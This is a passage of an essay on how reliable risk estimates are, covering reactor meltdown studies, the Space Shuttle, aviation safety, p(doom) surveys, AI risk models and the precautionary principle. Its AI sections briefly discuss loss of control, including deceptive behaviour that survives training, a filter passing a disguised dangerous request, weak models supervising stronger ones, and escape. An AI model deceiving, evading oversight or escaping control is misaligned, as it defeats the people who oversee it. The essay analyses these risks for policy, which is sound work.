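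Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error because of thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. The reviewers could not say whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate, but it might also have missed accident paths, which would have lowered it. The reviewers were also not convinced by the study's claim that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

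They still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience had already established. The largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the rule of three establishes only an upper limit of 1 in 100 per reactor per year.

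The NRC then withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that most policymakers had read. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, thought Lewis's group was too harsh. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, they were off by less than a factor of 4.

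On 28 March 1979, less than seven months after the Lewis report, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. The best defence of the Reactor Safety Study is that it had drawn attention to this kind of accident. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis's group had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this.

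The study's estimate of the meltdown rate is harder to judge. American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years when the meltdown happened, and at the study's rate the chance of one that early was a few per cent at most. But they have not had another since. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts 3,731 American reactor-years by the end of 2011, and at the study's rate the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was 17%. One meltdown in 3,731 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 150,000 reactor-years, so American experience cannot show that the estimate was wrong.

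It also cannot show that the estimate was right. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) concluded that the estimate of 1 in 20,000 could not be too low, but its largest set of data included US Navy reactors. Lewis's group had already questioned whether naval experience applied to power stations.

### Which accidents should count?

The world record contains more accidents, though some of them happened in types of reactor that Rasmussen's team did not study. Analysts disagree about how many there have been. The table compares Rose and Sweeting's count with those of the physicist Suvrat Raju, in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), and of a university research group, in Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

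| Count | Core-melt accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

Part of the difference comes from experimental reactors, which only Visualizing Energy counts. But even the two lists of commercial accidents agree on just three sites: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting also include a 1967 accident at Dumfries in Scotland. Raju omits Dumfries and adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive historical list.

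At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Rose and Sweeting count one accident because the meltdowns had a common cause. Raju prefers to count three because each reactor contributes its own operating time to the total. Counting three makes sense for estimating how likely a particular reactor is to melt down, while counting one makes sense for estimating how often the world will face a nuclear emergency.

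All of these rates are higher than the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000. Even over Rose and Sweeting's period, that estimate implies only 0.74 accidents on average and a less than 1% chance of four or more. But the pessimistic end of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, implies 3.7. The central estimate was therefore probably too low for the world's reactors, by a factor of about five using the shortest list and ten using the longest.

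Four accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Rose and Sweeting's 95% interval runs from 1 in 1,442 reactor-years to 1 in 13,548. Visualizing Energy lists no new accident between Fukushima and the end of 2021, a period of more than 4,000 reactor-years. Even at a rate of 1 in 3,700, there was about a 30% chance of having no accident in a period that long.

Visualizing Energy argues that today's risk is lower than the historical average, and reports that the frequency of core damage in American reactors fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. No American reactor melted down in those years, so the reported fall must be in the calculated frequency and can't be used to check the calculations.

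Later assessments of German and American reactors gave average results between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year. The highest is slightly above the rate Rose and Sweeting observed, so the method doesn't always underestimate the risk. Manufacturers give much lower figures for new designs. The French company Areva put the chance of core damage in its EPR reactor at about 1 in 1.4 million per year.

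Raju calculated that the accident record all but rules out such figures, even if reactors had become up to fifty times safer since the early days. The result depends heavily on that fiftyfold limit, since the observed accident rate is more than 500 times Areva's figure. The accidents also happened in older designs, so they cannot refute a claim about a new one. No record supports the claim either, and by the rule of three, confirming it would take about 4 million reactor-years without an accident, or over 9,000 years with 450 reactors.

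### Why the estimates tend to be low

The tsunami at Fukushima disabled twelve of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju supposes that each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing twelve in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Professional analysts do allow for common causes, so this calculation oversimplifies their work. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the problem remains because the standard professional calculation cannot represent any dependence between the event that starts an accident and the systems that should stop it. They conclude that this biases the result downwards. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, add that analysts usually model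 one reactor at a time, as if little outside the plant could affect it. But an earthquake or a flood can strike every reactor on a site, along with the roads and power lines that rescuers need.

The estimates were less accurate about the size of accidents than about their number. Sornette and colleagues compared predicted losses with a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents, and found that events costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as predicted. They explain the gap with a simple model in which each failure has a fixed chance of setting off another that multiplies the damage. In the data, losses ten times as large are still about a fifth as common, so a few huge accidents account for most of the cost. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which uses a database of 174 accidents, attributes nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946 to Fukushima alone, so a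 tally made just before that accident in March 2011 would have missed more than half of the total.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers made a much larger error. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

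The Shuttles flew 135 missions before NASA retired them in 2011. Two ended in disaster, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers'.

Before the first Shuttle was lost, NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman allowed for especially careful inspection and for the early flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding mistakes. He thought a failure rate a little below 1 in 100 per rocket might be achievable, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. The Shuttle used two of these rockets, so the risk per flight was about twice as high. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the record had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability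 of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They gave no evidence that carrying a crew made the hardware that much more reliable.

Before a booster seal failed on Challenger, officials had also misread warnings from their own flights. Hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a seal did not fail until the damage was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam when the first truck crosses a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

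The engineers' estimate of the total failure rate proved more accurate than any estimate built from a list of causes could have been. Feynman examined the rockets, the engines and the computers, but nobody made a similar study of the external fuel tank or the orbiter. In 2003, foam from the tank struck Columbia's wing, and the orbiter disintegrated on its return. A failure rate for whole rockets includes failures from causes that nobody has thought of, which a fault tree cannot include. When a similar machine has a long enough record, a simple count of its failures is a useful check on the detailed analysis.

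### Comparing energy technologies

Some estimates will never be checked against a decisive count of outcomes. Examples include the 63 studies Stirling compared on the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy, whose results were orders of magnitude apart. The studies were meant to help policymakers find the least harmful option, and Stirling considers this one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. Yet the ranges overlapped so much that a government could use them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

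This comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy, and some of the disagreement may be legitimate. A coal plant near a city harms more people than one in a desert, and analysts disagree about how to value a death or a damaged forest. Two studies whose estimates differ a hundredfold might both be correct because they answer different questions. But a minister who reads only one of them sees the result of only one set of assumptions about location and value. To compare technologies fairly, the minister would need to know whether different assumptions change the ranking.

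### Why airliners are so safe

Civil aviation looks like the great success of calculated safety. In 1929, commercial flights had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal accidents a year, according to Downer's review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*.

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, thinks calculation deserves little of the credit. Engineers who want a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours must understand every condition likely to arise in that time, and each tenfold improvement requires them to understand conditions ten times as rare. The critical systems of modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours, and Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that no test or model is realistic enough to reveal everything that might happen in that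 time.

*Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost part of its fuselage in the air in 1988, to argue that some failures are unforeseeable even in principle. Such failures will surprise engineers who have made no mistake by the standards of their profession. Downer calls them "rational accidents", as distinct from the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", which Perrow attributes to the structure of complex systems rather than the limits of engineering knowledge.

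In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the high reliability of airliners to decades of learning from crashes and close calls. Manufacturers investigated failures at great expense and accepted findings of fault. They also kept the basic design stable, delaying or giving up new materials and layouts that promised a commercial advantage, so that what they learned from one aircraft still applied to the next. Regulators could not fully enforce this restraint. They could demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" of an old one, but no rule could define exactly what counted as a light modification.

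Technologies cannot be made safe this way if many failures would be unacceptable. By 2021, the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 170 million hours, spread over many designs. That is less than a fifth of the billion hours in which a critical airliner system is supposed to fail only once.

One objection is that engineers can learn from minor failures too. Nuclear operators do seem to have learned from minor failures how to avoid more of them, but it is less clear how much they learned about avoiding the worst ones. According to Rose and Sweeting, the known rate of incidents and accidents at nuclear power plants fell from about 1 per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 per 250 in 2010, although very few of those events were meltdowns. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate dropped by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, but they found no significant change in the proportion of events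 that became very expensive. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* does find a change in the pattern of losses soon after Three Mile Island, though it did not prevent Fukushima.

### What the estimates are good for

Despite this mixed record, risk analysts have a strong argument that an assessment can improve a design even when its final figure is wrong. While tracing accident paths, Rasmussen's team found that a problem with a one-way valve was the largest contributor to the chance of a meltdown in one type of reactor. The affected plants had dealt with the problem by the time Lewis's group reported. That was worth doing whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. Sornette and colleagues say that specialists have long regarded these assessments mainly as a basis for technical discussion among designers, operators and regulators, rather than as measurements of the true risk.

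But regulators also compare the estimates with numerical targets. The NRC's goal is a calculated core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and India's guidelines for new plants suggest 1 in 100,000. If an analyst overlooks a way an accident could happen, the calculated frequency is too low and the plant meets the target more easily. Such omissions can also distort the ranking of dangers. Rasmussen's team considered earthquakes a negligible part of the risk to American reactors, but an earthquake and its tsunami later caused the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the most expensive nuclear accident on record.

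Lewis's group recommended calculating absolute probabilities only when there are adequate data and a way to quantify the uncertainty, and otherwise using the trees to map how accidents could unfold. That advice has held up well. The later record supports using the trees to compare versions of one design, find weak points and decide what to inspect first. It also supports rough estimates, within a factor of ten or so, when enough failures of similar machines have been counted. It does not support certifying a new design as safe to one in a million, or ranking very different technologies by a single number.

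AI developers are further from meeting Lewis's conditions than reactor engineers were. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the classical method assumes analysts can identify most of the ways a system could fail in advance. It describes an adaptation for AI in which assessors trace paths from a system's characteristics to harm, assign broad bands of risk instead of single probabilities, and record their assumptions. If reactors are a guide, developers will find the paths and assumptions more useful than the bands.

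## What can a probability of AI catastrophe tell a policymaker?

Reactor engineers can count failed pumps and valves, but most published figures for an AI catastrophe come from asking people for their "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will end very badly. The answers are percentages, so they look calculated even when nobody has calculated anything.

### Where the numbers come from

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of AI catastrophe given by well-known researchers and executives, from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). These figures often describe different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,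 as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Gulf News reports that Amodei's colleague Evan Hubinger, who warned that AI could kill all humans, put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade. A disaster that most people survived might count toward Amodei's figure but not Hubinger's.

Surveys at least use standard wording. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The organizers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version set no time limit, another asked about the next 100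 years, and the third asked only about harm from people's inability to control AI. The median probability was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

Forecasting tournaments also include superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts spend months trying to persuade each other. FRI now also runs a regular panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's newest survey of catastrophic risks, from May and June 2026. Panel members gave separate answers for slow AI progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches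 or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% | Middle 90% of answers: 0% to 70% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half: about 0% to 1% |
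| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% | Not given |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Same | 10% | Not given |

Answers also vary with who is asked and how. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard and were asked nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way.

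Policymakers cannot resolve researchers' disagreement by consulting chatbots. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing. An official who consulted several models would find far more agreement than exists among researchers.

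Some analysts split a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and warned that averages mislead when the steps are very uncertain. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds between the two. Each step averages 50%, so the average for all three is 12.5%. Yet the risk is below 1% in half of the eight possible combinations, and most of the average comes from the one where every step is at 90%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. But in this example, a government that has to decide before it knows which combination is real still faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. The spread also shows how much the government could gain by learning more about the steps.

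### The case against using them

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give no weight to estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. Forecasters have compared AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

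A forecaster could instead rely on a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how much damage a larger asteroid would do, given its size. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and no comparable theory exists for either.

That leaves personal judgement, which people might still trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting an AI catastrophe. They add that exaggerating rare dangers hardly worsens a forecaster's results under ordinary scoring. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about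 100 million forecasts for the first to do reliably better on a standard scoring rule.

This example overstates the problem, because nearly all of those forecasts concern events that are not rare. A tester could look only at events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. If none of 300 such events occurred, that would be good evidence, by the rule of three, that 1% was too high. But this test does not answer the objection about elections.

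Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. AI Impacts has some evidence against a related suspicion, that worried researchers were more likely to answer its survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. That makes it unlikely that an excess of worried respondents explains the result. It is also hard to attribute the 5% to expertise when people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer.

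Officials may misread the number they receive. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

### What the numbers can still do

AI Impacts agrees that its respondents' forecasts are unreliable, but argues that governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology and one that regulates it are both betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. Surveying many fairly well-informed people may produce a better guess than relying on one official's unstated judgment.

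Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. As a reader pointed out beneath their essay, someone who thinks the risk can't be estimated is poorly placed to say which policies raise it. Their better argument is that a state can't legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their probability estimates. People who fear a catastrophe would put the burden of proof on developers instead, and surveys can't settle who should bear it.

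Policymakers can learn from why forecasters disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI examined its risks together. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes some of the reasons. The concerned group gave weight to long theoretical arguments and to cases where a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and expected sweeping changes to come slowly. Another year of test results on AI models may therefore not bring the two groups together.

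How much the gap matters depends on the decision. A doctoral researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends setting the threshold for action before asking about the probability. Many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median forecast from FRI's expert panel is far lower, at 1% by 2030 even if progress is rapid. But a government might require developers to report serious incidents if it thought the risk this century was above 0.1%, since reporting is a small burden. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration put the risk above 0.1%, so they could support the rule without settling their dispute.

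Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would replace the single number with a range. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence supports a star on one face in six (he calls this belief) and allows for stars on up to four in six (plausibility). A guess based on the visible faces alone would be one in three. For an AI catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, who claims no ignorance, therefore gives the same 25% probability as one with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, whose ignorance is 0.996.

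Lohn therefore suggests that officials keep asking for the probability and add two questions, one about how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and one about how strong the evidence against it is. This takes little effort and would immediately distinguish those two experts. Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% reflect ignorance, the experts' combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they reflect certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges this problem, and it is a good reason to show ministers each expert's answers separately.

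Forecasts of smaller, nearer events are easier to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept them as a guide for policy. In April and May 2026, FRI's panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the evaluation organization METR had measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. One result is only weak evidence about a panel's skill, but it is a reason to pay more attention to the panel's answers for rapid progress, where its median risk by 2100 is five times as high.

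### Modelling a scenario

Touzet and colleagues want developers to describe how a harm could happen before anyone quantifies the risk. Their kind of risk model combines a scenario that traces the steps from a hazard to a harm with an estimate of how likely and how severe each step is. Most published attempts at quantification stop at an AI model's test scores. A hacking test measures what the AI model can do, but the damage also depends on who uses it, what they attack and how good the defences are, so the score is only one input to a risk model.

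Some methods for analysing AI risk adapt older engineering tools, including the fault and event trees used for reactors. A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, such as people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Possible causes, such as deceptive behaviour that training failed to remove, go on the left, with the barriers that might stop them, such as adversarial testing. The consequences go on the right, with the measures that might limit them, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. Another method treats the release of a model as a system of controllers and feedback, to identify unsafe commands. For example, an automated filter might approve a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions while the human who could overrule it responds too late. This can happen without any component breaking, so a list of component failures could easily miss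 it.

Analysts can get the numbers from the expert elicitation described earlier. In one study that Touzet and colleagues review, cybersecurity specialists looked at the hardest tasks a language model could solve and estimated how often attackers with such a model would complete one step of an attack. A Bayesian network then links the steps, so evidence about one changes the estimates for the others.

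Touzet and colleagues also looked at five industries and found that each combines probabilities with fixed requirements or scenarios.

| Industry | Use of probabilities | Fixed requirement or scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Estimated frequency of core damage | The plant must withstand listed accidents, such as a major coolant pipe break |
| Civil aviation | Hazards ranked by likelihood and severity | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
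| Cybersecurity | Simulated financial losses | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring the chance of an attack |
| Finance | Limits on likely losses | Banks must test themselves against a set scenario, such as a severe recession |
| Submarines | Mainly new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries | Verified evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them.

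Touzet and colleagues draw two lessons. Regulators in such industries often require risk modelling, and international bodies often set the standards for it, so the first lesson is that governments need to decide who should model AI risks, who should audit the work and who should see the results. The second is that AI also needs some pass-or-fail requirements. They argue that the probability of the most severe harms "must" be zero, and they call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

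The survey supports the first lesson better than the demand for zero. A severity score for a software flaw guarantees nothing, and passing its tests shows only that a nuclear plant can withstand the accidents on the regulator's list. The tsunami at Fukushima exceeded what the plant could withstand. Touzet and colleagues explain why such a list would be even less complete for AI: general-purpose models have too many uses and can find ways around rules. Pass-or-fail tests are still worth having, because an official can check whether a developer has passed one but can't check a claim that the risk is one in a million.

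### One misuse scenario, link by link

Suppose somebody with no scientific training uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon. To estimate the risk of harm, one proposal that Touzet and colleagues review multiplies three probabilities: that the dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. Splitting these a little further shows where evidence is lacking.

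| Link | Available evidence | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows enough to help | Tests of biological knowledge | Measured |
| It helps despite its safeguards | Testers' attempts to get round them | Partly measured, since testers can find a hole but cannot show that none is left |
| Somebody wants to do this and tries | A few past attempts | Judged |
| The help makes a novice more likely to succeed in a laboratory | A randomized trial | Measured, for mid-2025 models |
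| The result spreads and kills many people | Natural outbreaks, which may not be comparable | Mostly judged |

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pooling results across individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

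A ratio like this is useful even though nobody knows the other probabilities. If AI multiplies the chance of success in the laboratory by 1.4 and changes nothing else, it raises the risk from this whole path by 40%, whatever the risk was before. However, the trial's range runs from a moderate reduction in that chance to more than a doubling. The trial also doesn't measure whether AI might persuade more people to try, or help trained scientists more than novices. Most importantly, it tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so its result is no reason for reassurance about the models of December 2026. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would be slow and expensive, but it would replace a guess with a measurement for one of the steps that AI is most likely to change.

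Analysts have to ask people for estimates of the links that nobody can measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI passed certain tests or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The estimates are still judgements, but each is tied to a test result or a policy, so an official can see which developments would change the experts' minds.

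### Should developers calculate the chance of losing control?

In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies trying to build superintelligence calculate and publish the probability that humans will lose control of it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant". The name comes from the story about Arthur Compton and the odds of igniting the atmosphere, although the physicists' report on that risk gave no odds.

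Tegmark has a method in mind. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, and measured how the supervisors' success fell as the gap in ability grew. For a gap so large that the stronger side would be expected to take about 91% of the points in a chess match, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 15% of the time in the other three. Tegmark puts the Compton constant at about 90%.

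A company that published such a calculation would have to state its assumptions publicly, and outsiders could challenge them, as they did CERN's. Tegmark also hopes that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would be more willing to agree on international safety rules. But the games cover only one part of how control could be lost. A company would still have to judge whether a real system would try to escape, whether other safeguards would stop it, and whether results from games apply to superintelligence. It could choose favourable answers to each and arrive at a very small number, much as reactor makers have done for new designs.

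A government would learn more from a high estimate than from a low one. If a developer's analysis gave a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the developer would be admitting this against its commercial interest, and the government would have a strong reason to intervene. Some sceptics would disagree, because they think frightening warnings help AI companies attract investors. If the analysis instead gave a chance of one in a million, most of the risk would come from the possibility that the analysis was wrong. The government would then learn more from the measured success rates and the list of assumptions than from the overall probability.

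## How much evidence should be required before acting?

A government that cannot get a reliable estimate of the probability of harm still has to decide whether to restrict a technology. The best-known guidance is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have established a harm. West German officials developed it for environmental policy in the 1970s, and many laws and treaties now include a version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people support the principle for two main reasons. They do not want uncertainty to excuse inaction, and they think health and the environment often need protection before the science is settled.

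### Three versions of the principle

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle. They declared that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay but leaves open what a government should do.

A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote a much stronger version of the precautionary principle in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. Medicines regulation already works roughly like this, because a company may not sell a new drug until it has given regulators evidence of safety and benefit.

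Some philosophers and lawyers defend a narrower version that covers only catastrophic or irreversible harm.

| | Weak | Strong | Catastrophe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat to health or the environment | A realistic route to catastrophe, with no reliable probability |
| **Requirement** | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay affordable protection | Do not proceed until the activity is shown to be safe | Avoid the option with the worst possible outcome |
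| **Burden of proof** | People who want protection must make a case, but do not need proof | The developer must show safety | Critics must show that the route is realistic, and the developer must then rule it out |

None of these versions settles a dispute automatically. Luján and Todt, who classify the uses of precaution, point out that the principle gives officials a framework for arguing about technological risks but leaves them a lot of discretion. Renn and Stirling tried to reduce that discretion in a model for European regulators. Officials would first screen a threat for seriousness and uncertainty, then give it a "precautionary appraisal" if the science was uncertain. Precaution here changes how closely officials examine a danger and does not automatically lead to a ban.

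### Does the strong version forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle. Almost every choice, including doing nothing, threatens somebody's health or some part of the environment. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage but leave some people short of food. A cautious drug regulator protects patients from side effects while other patients die waiting for a treatment. If any threat triggers the principle, it forbids both banning the crops and allowing them, so no government can obey it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. Vivid dangers come to mind easily, losses hurt more than missed gains, and many people assume that nature is benign.

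After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less electricity in very cold weather, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself.

Defenders of the strong version can reply that it puts the burden of proof only on people who introduce something new. The rule is then clear enough to follow, and drug regulators apply a similar one while still approving new medicines. But it leaves out any harm that a blocked technology would have prevented, so this reply answers Sunstein's logical objection but not his practical one.

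People disagree about how large those lost benefits are. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, argues that the precautionary principle has too often led regulators to stop weighing risks against benefits. Todt and Lujan (2014) accept that precaution can hold back particular technologies but reject the claim that it hinders innovation in general, because it can also push research in new directions.

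The weak version of the precautionary principle avoids the problem if regulators fully account for the harm from both wrongly blocking a technology and wrongly allowing one. Kaivanto (2025) applies this idea to AI and argues that, under this condition, the weak version is compatible with its usual rival, the "innovation principle".

A simple calculation shows what this implies for the standard of evidence. Let p be the probability that a technology is harmful, M the cost of allowing it if it is, and F the benefit lost by restricting it if it is harmless. If the restriction works, it is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or in other words when

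p > F / (F + M).

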